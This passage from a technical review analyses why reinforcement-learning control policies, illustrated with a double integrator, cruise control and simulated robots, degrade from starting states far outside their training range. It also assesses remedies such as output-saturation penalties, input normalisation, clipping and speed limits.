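| 2 | −1.52 | 0.59 | −3.65 |
| 4 | −1.93 | 1.14 | −3.29 |
| 8 | −2.00 | 1.99 | −0.03 |
| 9 | −2.00 | 2.15 | 0.74 |
| 40 | −2.00 | 3.00 | 3.81 |

This network brings the mass back to the target from any start at rest within 8 units, but from 9 units it drives the mass away forever. An experimenter who trained and tested it only from rest within 4 units would not see this failure.

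The dead zone also includes more ordinary distances when the mass is moving. A mass 4 units from the target and moving away from it at 4 units per second passes the 8-unit point before the network can stop it, and never returns. Overshoot can produce such a state, so a policy that brakes late may fail completely if it overshoots into its dead zone.

Replacing the second term, $3\tanh(0.1p)$, with $\tanh(0.3p)$ removes the problem. The linear approximation near the target stays the same, but far away the second neuron can contribute only 1 against the first neuron's 2, so the mass returns from every start. The two networks apply equal and opposite forces at large distances, yet it is almost impossible to tell from small states which of them training has produced.

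Saturation directly causes the reversal here. In a ReLU network without biases, the action at $(40, 0)$ always has the same sign as the action at $(4, 0)$, so a network that pushes a resting mass the right way at 4 units also does so at 40. The choice of tanh therefore affects whether the action reverses, which the straightness of the boundary doesn't show. The ReLU network can still act wrongly in directions that training rarely covered, and biases can bring the reversal back.

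### Networks with ReLU and biases

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with ReLU and biases, and again saw straight lines, as the theory of ReLU networks predicts.

The result widens their general claim, because ReLU networks, which many practitioners use, also have a straight boundary far from the target. But it weakens the explanation in their abstract that the boundary changes from a curve to a line because tanh saturates. Replacing tanh with ReLU would still produce straight lines.

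The experiment changed the activation and the biases together. Training tanh networks with biases and ReLU networks without them would separate the two effects.

### Is the effect independent of the algorithm?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the degradation comes from inherent attributes of the policy network and is consistent across algorithms. Part of this conclusion did not require an experiment, because a tanh network's sector edges become straight at a large enough distance for any weights, whichever algorithm produced them.

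The experiment adds information about the distance at which the boundary straightens. If an algorithm had kept the first-layer weights ten times smaller, the boundary would have stayed curved ten times farther out, possibly well past 40 units. The four training methods were quite different, but every agent in the plots had weights large enough for the boundary to straighten within the tested range.

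Zhang and colleagues do not report the training range, the number of random seeds or a table of returns, which limits what can be concluded from the experiment. Without the training range, it is unclear whether the start at −10 was already unfamiliar to the policies or only the starts at −20 and −40 were. Without the returns, readers cannot calculate how much each algorithm's shortfall from the optimal return grew. The released code may supply some of these details.

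The paper also shows the best-performing agents. If even these overshoot from far away, bad luck in training can't be the whole explanation, but selecting them hides how often each algorithm produces a worse network. An algorithm that fails in 80 per cent of runs still has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success in ten runs, and the plot of its best agent might look no different from a reliable algorithm's.

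*Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 50 runs each of SAC, DDPG and TD3 on a simulated industrial control task. The DDPG and TD3 runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, depending on the random initialisation. SAC's results varied widely. Comparing only each algorithm's best run would have missed these patterns.

The same experiments suggest another possible source of bang-bang behaviour. A failed DDPG policy kept switching between extreme actions when the task required a steady intermediate one. The proposed explanation is that DDPG's critic overestimates the value of extreme actions, which would make the training method the cause. The double integrator can't distinguish this cause from saturation in the network, because full force in one direction or the other is correct in almost every state of that task.

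The algorithm could also influence the boundary. DDPG, TD3 and SAC store past experience in a replay buffer, so they keep learning from the erratic trajectories of early training for some time. PPO learns from fresh trajectories and then discards them. With the same starting positions, the replay-based algorithms might therefore learn from a wider range of states for longer.

The choice of starting states can change which algorithm does best. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (2026), random starts favoured TD3 and SAC, whose replay buffers then held more varied experience, while a fixed start favoured PPO. Those tests don't measure performance at larger state norms, but they show why comparisons between algorithms are hard to interpret when the training range isn't reported.

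The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also affect where a controller chooses correctly. *Error whitening* (2026) includes a double integrator whose best policy is bang-bang, with actions of −1 and 1. The networks estimate the value of each action, and the controller takes the action with the higher estimate. All the networks had the same architecture and initial weights, but the four optimisers produced controllers that chose correctly in different states. The controller trained with the Gauss-Newton method matched the optimal policy almost everywhere outside a narrow region. Newton's method and a newer optimiser called Muon left larger regions of disagreement, and Adam, the usual choice in deep learning, never solved the task.

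This is the closest evidence that the training method can change a switching boundary while the architecture stays fixed. It doesn't replicate the four-algorithm experiment, because the networks estimate values instead of outputting actions, and the comparison covers how well they learned the task, not how they behave ten times farther away.

A policy can also do badly in unfamiliar states because it already does badly in familiar ones. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026) compares the two algorithms on a two-armed space robot, using both familiar targets and unseen ones at the edge of the workspace. PPO seldom completed the task even on familiar targets, although it brought both hands within 5 centimetres of them in about half of the episodes. Further tests suggested that the discount factor, the length of training and the details of the reward were not the cause, but each test used only one seed. Testing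 only on the unseen targets could have made this weakness look like a failure to generalise.

A fair test on the double integrator would train perhaps twenty networks with each algorithm, using the same sets of initial weights and the same starting positions. It would measure the slope of the outer boundary, the distance at which the boundary straightens, and the growth in extra cost from 10 to 40 units, and it would count the networks with dead zones. If networks trained by one algorithm differed from each other as much as from networks trained by the others, the claim of independence would be much stronger. No replication or direct follow-up of the Zhang and colleagues experiment is known from 2024 to 2026, so this comparison remains undone.

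The evidence so far supports independence from the training algorithm only for the straightening, not for the slope or dead zones. The slope largely determines whether a mass released from 40 units overshoots by 22 units or by none, and dead zones determine whether it returns.

### Equal reward, different behaviour under new conditions

A policy's algorithm, architecture and training reward together may not determine how well it performs in unfamiliar conditions. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, using a simulated fly that follows an odour plume to its source. The policy was a recurrent network of 64 neurons, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. It had been trained with PPO in a constant wind.

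They then searched for a different policy close to the trained one. At each step, they moved the weights in a direction that barely changed an estimate of the reward but made the actions as different as possible from the original ones. They then corrected any drift in the estimate. The trained policy surged upwind inside the plume and swept from side to side when it lost the scent. One policy they found followed the edge of the plume smoothly, with fewer sweeps and a comparable return.

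Huang and colleagues tested policies along this path in three new conditions, with 240 starts in each: a 45-degree turn in the wind partway through the episode, a plume with a tenth of its usual odour puffs, and noisy wind. The original policy failed in every episode with a sparse plume or noisy wind, while the alternative reached the source in some of them. When the wind turned, the alternative succeeded more than twice as often as the original. The search had selected only for different actions at a similar reward, not for robustness.

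The improvement didn't last, and by the twentieth step of the search, performance had collapsed in all conditions, including the constant wind used in training. The policies were robust along only a limited part of the search path, and the search started from only one trained policy.

A second example involved a simulated four-legged robot whose policy had two layers of 256 tanh neurons. The alternative again matched the original's average return, but it had a different gait and failed on different starts. The original sometimes stood almost still for a whole episode. The alternative got stuck less often but occasionally reared up so high that the simulator ended the episode.

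The policies in each pair share the same kind of network but behave differently, which suggests that architecture alone doesn't determine their behavior. These results don't directly test the effect of larger state norms, because a turning wind or a thinner plume changes the physics and the pattern of observations rather than starting the same system farther from its target. They also don't establish that DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO would converge to different members of such a family, because a separate search procedure found the alternatives.

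The two hand-built tanh networks in the discussion of dead zones are a similar example for the norm. If training only covers starts within 4 units, the reward does little to favor the network without a dead zone, and the outcome may depend on the initial weights, the order of the training data or the algorithm.

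## Comparisons with optimal controllers and benchmark tests

A cruise-control experiment measured how much the extra cost over the optimum grew outside the training range, which the double-integrator results do not show. The extra cost roughly tripled for a network with ReLU neurons in its hidden layers instead of tanh. In tests on simulated walking robots, results with the same algorithm and kind of network ranged from almost complete failure to no loss. How badly a policy degrades therefore depends heavily on the system it controls.

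### A cruise controller measured against the optimum

Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, trained a DDPG policy to keep a car one second behind the car in front. The state consists of the gap error $e$, which is negative when the car is too close, the leader's speed minus the follower's, $w$, and the follower's acceleration $a$. The network outputs a commanded acceleration $u$. If the leader keeps a constant speed,

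$$\dot e = w - a,\qquad \dot w = -a,\qquad \dot a = \frac{u-a}{0.1},\qquad -3\le u\le 2.$$

The difference $e - w$ changes at the rate $w$, and $w$ changes at the rate $-a$, so the task is the double integrator again, with a 0.1-second lag and stronger braking than acceleration.

The cost at each step is the average of three absolute values: the gap error divided by 15 metres, the commanded acceleration divided by 3 m/s², and the jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) divided by 50 m/s³. Unlike travel time, this cost penalises acceleration and jerk directly, so full force is not always the best action.

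For the benchmark, an optimiser used the exact equations to choose all the commands of an episode at once. The equations are linear and the function it minimises is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall. Lin and colleagues also tested model predictive control (MPC), which optimises the commands for the next few seconds, applies only the first and then repeats the calculation from the new state.

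The policy network had two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. Training episodes started with gap errors between −5 and 5 metres. The tests used 75 starts in that range and 75 with gap errors from −20 to −10 metres, as can happen when another car cuts in. In both sets, initial speed differences and accelerations were within their training ranges.

| Initial gap error | DDPG, extra cost | MPC, extra cost |
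|---|---|---|
| −5 to 5 m | 5.8% | −0.1% |
| −20 to −10 m | 17.2% | 0.0% |

The small negative value for MPC indicates roughly how large the benchmark's numerical error is, and this error is far too small to affect the comparison. Within the outer set, the extra cost rose with the size of the initial gap error.

The loss was gradual, and the policy evidently handled nearly all of the 75 outer starts, but less efficiently. In a separate test from a single start, MPC with too short a planning horizon had a cost nearly 15 times the benchmark's. One failure on that scale among the outer starts would have raised their average cost by about 18 per cent, more than the entire increase observed.

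The network had no hidden tanh neurons, so their saturation can't explain this loss. Lin and colleagues did use batch normalisation, but after training it normally just multiplies and shifts values inside the network by fixed amounts. The network is then still piecewise linear, and its switching boundary is straight far enough out. A mild loss at two to four times the training limit would fit a boundary that continues along the tangent to the correct curve, but nobody has plotted this network's boundary, so this explanation is a guess.

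The true training range was probably wider than the starting range. Lin and colleagues mention that gap errors could exceed 15 metres while the policy was exploring, so training may have partly covered some of the outer starts. The policy also learned from discounted rewards but was tested on undiscounted cost, which may account for some of the extra cost in both sets.

The experiment covers one algorithm and one network shape, and all its outer starts were too close to the leader rather than too far behind. Lin and colleagues trained the policy three times and kept the run with the lowest cost, so the 17.2 per cent comes from a good run rather than a typical one. The experiment does not show whether tanh would have made the loss worse, because they did not train a tanh network the same way.

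### An inaccurate vehicle model

MPC lost its advantage when the car's behavior no longer matched the equations in its model. With a delay of up to 0.2 seconds between a command and its execution, the two controllers had similar costs. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, MPC kept oscillating and had a much higher cost, while the DDPG policy settled with no remaining gap error.

Lin and colleagues then simulated a 2015 Toyota Prius in detail, with a 0.2-second delay and a limit on engine power, as it followed a lead vehicle through three standard speed profiles.

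| Speed profile | Extra cost of MPC over DDPG | Largest gap error, DDPG | Largest gap error, MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 52.2% | 0.9 m | 0.6 m |
| City | 7.5% | 7.4 m | 1.4 m |
| Aggressive | 22.2% | 27.2 m | 21.8 m |

MPC kept the gap more accurately but changed its acceleration more abruptly, so it had the higher total cost. In the aggressive profile, the leader's acceleration went well beyond what the follower could match, and the gap error under DDPG grew to more than five times the training limit, but DDPG still had the lower cost. A policy can lose efficiency outside its training range and still be preferable to a planner with a wrong model.

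Lin and colleagues suggest that DDPG tolerates modelling errors because its theory allows for random transitions between states. This is doubtful here, because the only randomness in training came from the starting states and a little exploration noise. A simpler possible explanation is that the network's output changed more smoothly than the planner's and so incurred a smaller jerk penalty.

### Simulated robots with wider starting states

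Policies can be fragile even without hidden neurons. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained linear policies, which multiply the state by a matrix and add a constant, on standard simulated robots. They also trained policies that first pass the state through a fixed set of sine waves. On the usual walking task, the linear policy walked about as well as a published neural network, scoring 5,234 to the network's 5,594.

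Linear policies and policies built from sine waves both worked well only near the states they had visited in training. Small disturbances made the walker fall, and it couldn't get up. A simulated swimmer couldn't turn back after a change of heading. Neither kind of policy saturates, so the limited range of states covered in training must be part of the cause.

Rajeswaran and colleagues compared policies trained from narrow and from varied starting states. They pushed a walker and a one-legged hopper for half a second, turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees, and measured how far each robot travelled afterwards. The policies trained from varied starts, some of which had the walker lying on the ground, were the most robust. None of the policies had experienced pushes in training. But a fallen walker is in a new posture, so the test mostly concerns new directions in the state space rather than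 states with a larger norm.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) report the return for several widths of the starting-state distribution. They used TD3 to train policies with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and a final tanh on four simulated robots, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. In the narrow condition, every episode started in nearly the same posture. In the tests, they drew each joint angle at random from a fraction $\kappa$ of its mechanical range, so $\kappa = 1$ allows every angle the joint can reach.

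A wide range of starting states is harder for any controller, so Reda and colleagues trained separate policies on each test distribution for comparison. These policies are not optimal, but they show roughly what was achievable.

| Robot | $\kappa$ | Return, matched training | Return, narrow training | Narrow as share of matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 | 27% |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 | 11% |
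| Walker2D | 0.7 | 1,256 | 61 | 5% |
| Walker2D | 1 | 585 | 10 | 2% |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 1,623 | 1,287 | 79% |
| Hopper | 0.3 | 1,358 | 761 | 56% |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 995 | 397 | 40% |
| Ant | 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 | 52% |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 | 106% |

The table omits the two widest Hopper settings, because the paper gives identical numbers for both, which may be a misprint.

The contrast between Walker2D and HalfCheetah is the most informative result. Both robots have six joints, and the algorithm and hidden layers were the same. At $\kappa = 1$, the narrowly trained Walker2D policies lost nearly all their performance, while the narrowly trained HalfCheetah policies did slightly better than those trained on the wide distribution. Reda and colleagues attribute this difference to stability. HalfCheetah and Ant settle in a stable position after a fall, so very different starts soon lead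 to similar states, but a walker that starts off balance falls over.

Ant still lost about half its return, so stability doesn't guarantee a good result. But stability does explain why the network's actions in unfamiliar states may hardly matter in one system and be decisive in another. If the body goes back to familiar states by itself, a few wrong actions at the start do little harm.

These tests don't isolate the effect of the state vector's norm either. Wider joint angles make the vector longer, but randomizing the angles also changes its direction, and the joints' mechanical limits keep its length from growing anywhere near tenfold. The tests therefore can't confirm that a straight switching boundary caused the losses in Walker2D.

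### Recent tests on aircraft and robots

In tests from 2025 and 2026, some policies degraded gradually and others failed suddenly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026), policies were trained from a single initial attitude, then tested from attitudes up to 10 degrees away in each angle. They beat a conventional controller at the training attitude but generalised poorly to the others. Combining a policy with the conventional controller reduced the degradation in most cases. The most reliable combination limited how far the policy could alter the conventional controller's behaviour.

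A learned policy for landing a shape-changing quadrotor failed more abruptly. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) reports simulated landings in which a sideways push grew to twice the vehicle's total thrust. The policy recovered well until the push reached about 1.25 to 1.5 times the total thrust. Beyond that, it landed too hard or too far from the goal. Model predictive control degraded more gradually and often still reached the goal position, but it also often landed too hard.

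Actuator limits probably explain part of that threshold, since no controller can hold a position against a push stronger than the available thrust. The MPC result indicates that reaching the goal was often still possible, but it doesn't show whether a soft landing was possible too. Without knowing the best achievable landing for each push, we can't tell how much of the failure is due to the network.

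Policies don't always fail as soon as part of the state leaves its training range. The learned controller in *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) flew at up to 4.5 metres per second, three times the speeds in its training data, with steeper rolls and pitches than it had met before. This result doesn't rule out a loss of efficiency, because a controller can complete a fast flight and still track its path less accurately than an optimal controller would.

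A simulated legged robot also did better with a learned component than without one. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026), a network supplied reference motions to a model-based controller. Across 60 push conditions, the robot survived 77.3 per cent of the time with this combination, against 50.4 per cent with a controller based on model predictive control. For pushes to the left, the speed at which half the trials failed rose from 2.26 to 4.19 metres per second. According to the paper, the robustness of learned policies depends strongly on the disturbances used in training, so a high survival rate is not by itself evidence of good extrapolation.

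A map of successful starts would reveal a dead zone that an average over pushes or starts can hide. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 80,979 simulated starts to map where learned controllers can balance a pendulum on a cart without running off the track. The sampling spread outwards from starts that had already succeeded, so it could miss a separate successful region farther away. When tested on a detailed model of the laboratory equipment, a policy trained on that model succeeded from a much larger region than one trained on a simplified linear model. This difference comes from the physics each policy learned, not from the distance of the starts.

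### Tests with changed physics

A common benchmark design changes the physics without changing the starting states. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) varied quantities such as motor force, mass, length and friction in six simulated tasks. PPO policies with two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons succeeded in 78.2 per cent of episodes when trained and tested on the same fixed physics, and in 70.6 per cent when trained and tested on the same range of physics. Their combined score for physics outside the training conditions was 48.4 per cent.

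This fall looks like degradation from distant starts, but it can happen even if the policy is perfect for the original system. Suppose that the exact minimum-time controller for the double integrator faces a mass twice as heavy, so that full force produces an acceleration of 2.5 instead of 5. It still brakes at the distance that was right for the lighter mass, and from a start at rest at distance $P$ it overshoots by

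$$\frac{P}{3}.$$

With the changed mass, the overshoot is 1.3 units from a start 4 units away and 13.3 units from a start 40 units away, about a third of the distance in both cases. With the original mass and a straight switching boundary, the overshoot grows as a share of the distance. A test that changes only the mass can therefore produce a large loss in performance even if the network extrapolates correctly.

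Lower success rates in such tests can also reflect both the policy's mistakes and harder tasks. A hopper with a weaker motor may be unable to cover the required 20 metres under any controller. Packer and colleagues chose the parameter ranges by hand so that policies trained on the fixed physics would struggle in the middle range and fail in the extreme one. The size of the drop therefore partly reflects the benchmark's design.

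### Predicting the loss in advance

Ideally, an engineer could calculate the loss before a policy ever met unfamiliar conditions. Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2025), in *Koopman-Based Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning With Application to Wireless Communications*, attempt this with a linear model of the trained policy and its environment together. A Koopman operator describes a nonlinear system exactly by linear equations, but usually needs infinitely many variables. They approximate it with a matrix $K$ fitted to the average states in recorded runs, and represent any change in the environment as a disturbance $\bar w_k$ added at each step:

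$$\bar x_{k+1} = K\bar x_k + \bar w_k.$$

The largest amplification of a disturbance, over all frequencies $\omega$, is

$$G = \sup_\omega\, \sigma_{\max}\!\left((e^{j\omega}I - K)^{-1}\right),$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If the disturbance has size at most $\gamma$, the average state should deviate by at most $G\gamma$. A similar calculation bounds the change in the actions, and a limit on how quickly the reward can vary turns both into a bound on the lost return.

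Termehchi and colleagues applied the method to a drone that provides wireless coverage to 20 moving users. They obtained a gain $G$ of 2,914 for a SAC policy and 14,545 for a PPO policy. PPO also lost more reward when user speed, radio noise and signal absorption changed. The measured deviations stayed within the bounds, which they call conservative. The two policies also had different network sizes and discount factors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

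The eigenvalues of $K$ are the factors by which certain patterns in the state grow or shrink at each step. The largest published eigenvalues for both policies are slightly above 1 in magnitude, so the fitted model is unstable and a bound that adds up deviations over all time does not apply to it. $G$ also can't be smaller than one divided by the distance between any eigenvalue's magnitude and 1. For one of the listed SAC eigenvalues, this minimum is about 200,000, some 70 times the reported gain. A coarse set of test frequencies could have missed the peak. Until someone recalculates the gains, they only weakly support ranking SAC above PPO.

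The bound on the return is also only partly a prediction, because it includes the average spread of states and actions in the changed environment. That spread has to be measured there or obtained from an additional assumption.

Termehchi and colleagues' bound doesn't cover a mass that starts at 40 instead of 4, because they assume that the initial state is the same with and without the change. The linear model could still predict that trajectory, but without disturbances it would multiply the trajectory from 4 by ten. Any overshoot would remain the same share of the starting distance, so the model can't reproduce the growth in relative overshoot that a straight boundary causes.

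Here is an example in which a linear model fits perfectly inside the training range. Take the double integrator with saturated linear feedback,

$$a = -\operatorname{sat}(p + 2v),$$

and an actuator limit of 5. From rest at any distance up to 4, the command never reaches the limit, and the mass returns without overshoot. A linear model fitted to these trajectories would have no error at all, and would predict no overshoot from 400 units either. In reality the actuator saturates, and the mass overshoots by roughly 180 units.

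Neither more data from the same region nor a richer Koopman model would help predict saturation. A controller with no actuator limit would produce the same trajectories from within 4 units, so the limit can't be inferred from those recordings. A fitted curve can predict saturation only if saturation has already begun inside that range or if the model includes a known actuator limit.

The recordings don't include the network's action at $p = 40$ or $p = 400$, but anyone who has the weights can compute it without running the system there. If the physics is known, they can then simulate the whole trajectory. For the double integrator, this gives the actual overshoot instead of a bound.

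## Interventions: changing saturation, inputs, architecture or training range

Most published remedies for saturation keep the output tanh from saturating during training. They make training more reliable, but they can't directly correct a policy that brakes too late from far away, because the output tanh doesn't affect where the action changes sign. Changing the network's inputs helps more. Limiting the position input, for example, can make a policy that overshoots approach the target at a fixed speed instead. A network with the double integrator's scaling law built in could in principle switch from accelerating to braking at the right point from every distance.

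### Saturated outputs during training

In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) traced failed training runs to a saturated output. They used DrQ-v2, a relative of DDPG that learns from camera images, on five simulated tasks with unusually variable results. On the walking task, several of the 40 runs made no progress in the first half of training, and most of them never recovered. In the failed runs, the average action stayed close to the maximum force throughout. The slope of the output tanh was therefore almost zero, and the policy hardly changed.

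Other experiments tested alternative explanations for the variation between runs. Pairs of runs that shared initial weights and early experience ended with almost uncorrelated scores, so a bad starting network wasn't the cause. Replacing some of a trained policy's actions with random ones lowered the score gradually, so the task didn't require unusual precision. Starting with a pretrained image encoder did not reduce the variation between runs.

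Their remedies limit the pre-activation of the output tanh. One adds a small penalty on the square of the pre-activation. Another divides the last hidden layer's output vector by its length, so that the final layer always receives a vector of length 1.

| Change | Mean score, five tasks | Standard deviation, five tasks | Mean score, walking | Standard deviation, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 181 | 769 | 350 |
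| Penalty on the pre-activation | 468 | 100 | 956 | 15 |
| Unit-length features in the policy | 478 | 84 | 957 | 8 |
| Unit-length features in policy and critic | 568 | 92 | 962 | 7 |
| Learning rate raised gradually | 384 | 169 | 670 | 423 |
| Final weights 100 times smaller at the start | 279 | 199 | 386 | 444 |

The changes that limit the pre-activation throughout training eliminate the failures in walking. Starting with smaller weights doesn't eliminate them, which suggests that the saturation develops during training. Normalising the critic brings a further gain, so the policy's output wasn't the only source of instability.

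A similar penalty helped less in *VRL3* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2022), which also built on DrQ-v2 and penalised output pre-activations only when their magnitude exceeded 5. On Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated human-like hand, the penalty prevented saturation but had no significant effect on performance. On the control tasks that Bjorck and colleagues had used, it occasionally prevented exploration problems. Wang and colleagues point out that DrQ-v2 adds exploration noise after the tanh, so a saturated policy still tries new actions. Their Adroit policies also learned from expert demonstrations first, which may have kept them from getting stuck early.

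### Why the output tanh doesn't cause late braking

The final tanh preserves the sign of its input, so the action $5\tanh(z)$ is positive exactly when the pre-activation $z$ is positive. The switching boundary is therefore the set of states where $z = 0$, and it stays in the same place whether the output saturates at a norm of 4 or 4,000.

The same reasoning covers unit-length features. Let $\Lambda(s)$ be the output of the last hidden layer and $L$ the final weights, without an output bias. Normalisation replaces $L\Lambda(s)$ with

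$$\frac{L\Lambda(s)}{\|\Lambda(s)\|},$$

which has the same sign. Adding this step to a finished network would change how hard it pushes but not where it starts to brake. Training with normalisation could still produce different weights and so a different boundary, but nothing about the method favors a boundary that keeps curving.

A pre-activation threshold of 5 also permits almost full force, since $5\tanh(5)$ is 4.9995. The penalty applies only to states that occur in training, so a ReLU policy can stay below the threshold on all of them and still saturate outside the training range.

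More saturation at the output can even help. During training, SAC squashes a sample from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, but afterwards most implementations output $\tanh(\mu)$. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces*, point out that this isn't the most probable action, because tanh crowds probability towards the limits. The most probable action is $\tanh(u)$, where

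$$u = \mu + 2\sigma^2\tanh(u).$$

For $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the usual choice of action is 0.76, while the most probable action is 0.90. Chen and colleagues search for the most probable action numerically, which raised rewards on all four simulated humanoid tasks they tried. This correction moves actions closer to their limits, so output saturation evidently wasn't what limited these policies. Their term for the discrepancy, "distribution shift", refers to the distribution of actions, not to unfamiliar states.

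*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* penalizes the change in action from one step to the next. The penalty's weight rises when the change exceeds a threshold based on the actuator's rate limit, and falls otherwise. This smooths the control, but it can't bring a policy out of saturation. If two successive actions are both at the upper limit, the change is zero and so is the penalty. When the change isn't zero, saturation still weakens the penalty's gradient, which contains the slope of the output tanh as a factor. The penalty of Bjorck and colleagues is applied before the tanh, so saturation doesn't weaken its gradient.

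A policy can also do without the output tanh. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao et al., 2025) describes the common alternative, a truncated Gaussian, which draws actions only from the part of the bell curve between the limits. It also saturates, but more slowly, so it keeps a usable gradient at larger values of the mean $\mu$. With limits of ±1 and $\mu$ well above 1, the average action falls short of the limit by about $\sigma^2/(\mu-1)$, whereas the gap between $\tanh(\mu)$ and 1 shrinks exponentially. By symmetry, the truncated Gaussian's average action still has the same sign as $\mu$, so the choice between the two distributions doesn't move the switching boundary either.

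None of these experiments tests policies from distant starting states. The image-based and humanoid experiments evaluate policies on the tasks they trained on, and the flight-control study adds errors in the vehicle model, which change the physics. The results are good evidence that output saturation can ruin training, but they provide no evidence that it causes degradation at larger state norms.

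By contrast, saturation in the first hidden layer affects the boundary. An engineer could delay it by penalising large first-layer weights. The boundary could then keep bending farther out, but the penalty wouldn't make it bend correctly beyond the training range.

### Normalising the inputs

Input normalisation, which the robot controllers in *Sim and Real* use, rescales position and velocity by their means and standard deviations in training:

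$$\hat p = \frac{p - m_p}{\sigma_p},\qquad \hat v = \frac{v - m_v}{\sigma_v}.$$

Once these statistics are fixed, normalisation is linear, so a first layer with different weights and biases could do the same thing. Normalisation affects how training goes and where the neurons saturate, but the boundary far from the target remains as straight as before.

Recomputing the statistics for the new range has a much larger effect. Suppose a policy has learned the time-optimal curve for starts within 4 units, and the mass will now start up to 40 units away. On time-optimal trips, distances and their standard deviation grow by a factor of 10, while speeds and the standard deviation of velocity grow by $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16. With the new statistics and means of zero, the network gives the same output at $(40, 0)$ as it used to give at $(4, 0)$, and the same output at $(20, -14.1)$ as it used to give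 at $(2, -4.47)$. The parabola $p = -v|v|/10$ keeps its shape under this rescaling, so the old weights now give the correct boundary out to ten times the distance.

Rescaling the inputs moves the limit outward without retraining, but it has two drawbacks. The engineer needs good trajectories from 40 units away to compute the statistics, and the policy produces such trajectories only after the rescaling. The policy also becomes less precise near the target. If it used to leave the mass 0.05 units off, it now leaves it 0.5 units off.

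If both standard deviations grew by the same factor, the benefit would disappear. A straight boundary would keep its slope, and a curved one would have the wrong curvature.

### Clipping the inputs

Some implementations clip each input to a fixed range after normalising it. Suppose positions in training had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the clipping limit is 10 standard deviations. A mass at rest then produces the same input, $(10, 0)$, at $p = 12$ and at $p = 40$, so the network outputs the same action in both positions.

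Whether clipping the input at 10 helps depends on what the network does at 10. The hand-built network with a dead zone brings the mass back if it starts at rest within 8 units, but pushes it further out if it starts at rest at 9. At $p = 10$ it pushes outwards with a force of 1.4, so with a clipping limit of 10 it pushes in the same wrong direction with the same force at 12, 40 and 4,000.

A limit of 4 removes the dead zone. A mass at rest at 40 gives the input $(4, 0)$, for which the network's action pushes the mass towards the target. The mass accelerates to about 2.7 units per second, where the action for $p = 4$ is zero, and holds that speed until it is 4 units from the target. Clipping is therefore useful when the limit lies inside the region where the policy works, but a limit of 10 standard deviations is usually far outside it.

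Clipping also limits overshoot. Suppose a policy applies full force on both sides of the straight boundary $p = -kv$, with position clipped at $c$ and velocity left alone. Far from the target, the network receives $c$ as the position, so the action is zero at a speed of $c/k$ and the mass cruises at that speed. It starts to brake when it is $c$ units away and needs $(c/k)^2/10$ units to stop, so from distant starts it overshoots by

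$$\frac{c^2}{10k^2} - c$$

units if this is positive. For the line with $k = 0.707$, which suits a start at 10 units, clipping at 10 limits the overshoot to 10 units however far away the mass starts. Without clipping, the overshoot keeps growing with the starting distance. Clipping at 5 removes the overshoot completely.

### Speed limits

Clipping position at 5 in this example has the same effect as a speed limit of 7.07 units per second. The limit avoids overshoot and also makes this policy settle at the target sooner. The table gives calculated times from rest until the mass comes within 0.1 units of the target and stays there.

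| Starting distance | Time-optimal | Straight boundary, k = 0.707 | Same boundary, speed limit 7.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 s | 2.6 s | 2.6 s |
| 40 | 5.5 s | 13.2 s | 6.9 s |
| 100 | 8.7 s | 28.1 s | 15.4 s |
| 400 | 17.7 s | 115 s | 57.8 s |

The limit helps because it stops the mass from swinging back and forth across the target. Without it, a swing that reaches the switching line at speed $v$ takes $2v/5$ seconds and ends $2kv$ units closer to the target than it began. The distance from the target at successive turning points therefore shrinks at $5k$ units per second, or 3.5 in this example. With the limit, the mass travels straight to the target at $10k$, or 7.07 units per second.

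A speed limit removes the overshoot, but the limited policy still falls further behind the time-optimal controller as the starting distance grows. It takes 25 per cent longer from 40 units and more than three times as long from 400, because the limit is fixed while the best top speed rises with distance.

The position limit for clipping can be chosen from the training range. Suppose training covers every start from rest within 4 units of the target, and the policy is close to time-optimal there. Training then includes the position $p = 2$ at every speed from 0 to 4.47 towards the target. Clipping position at 2 gives a cruising speed of 4.47, so every state the network receives on a trip from rest lies inside its training range, whether the mass starts at 40 or at 4,000. The trip from 40 takes 9.8 seconds, against an optimum of 5.7, and ends without overshoot.

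Clipping at the full training distance of 4 would be riskier, because the cruising speed would depend on a part of the boundary that training never covered. The time-optimal curve passes through $p = 4$ at a speed of 6.3, and no trip from rest within 4 units reaches that speed.

This method works if the policy brakes correctly within its training range and moves towards the target when given the clipped position. It doesn't protect against speeds outside that range, such as when a shove sends the mass away at 20 units per second. A limiter outside the network that overrides the action whenever the mass moves too fast would handle that case too, if the actuator can slow the mass down.

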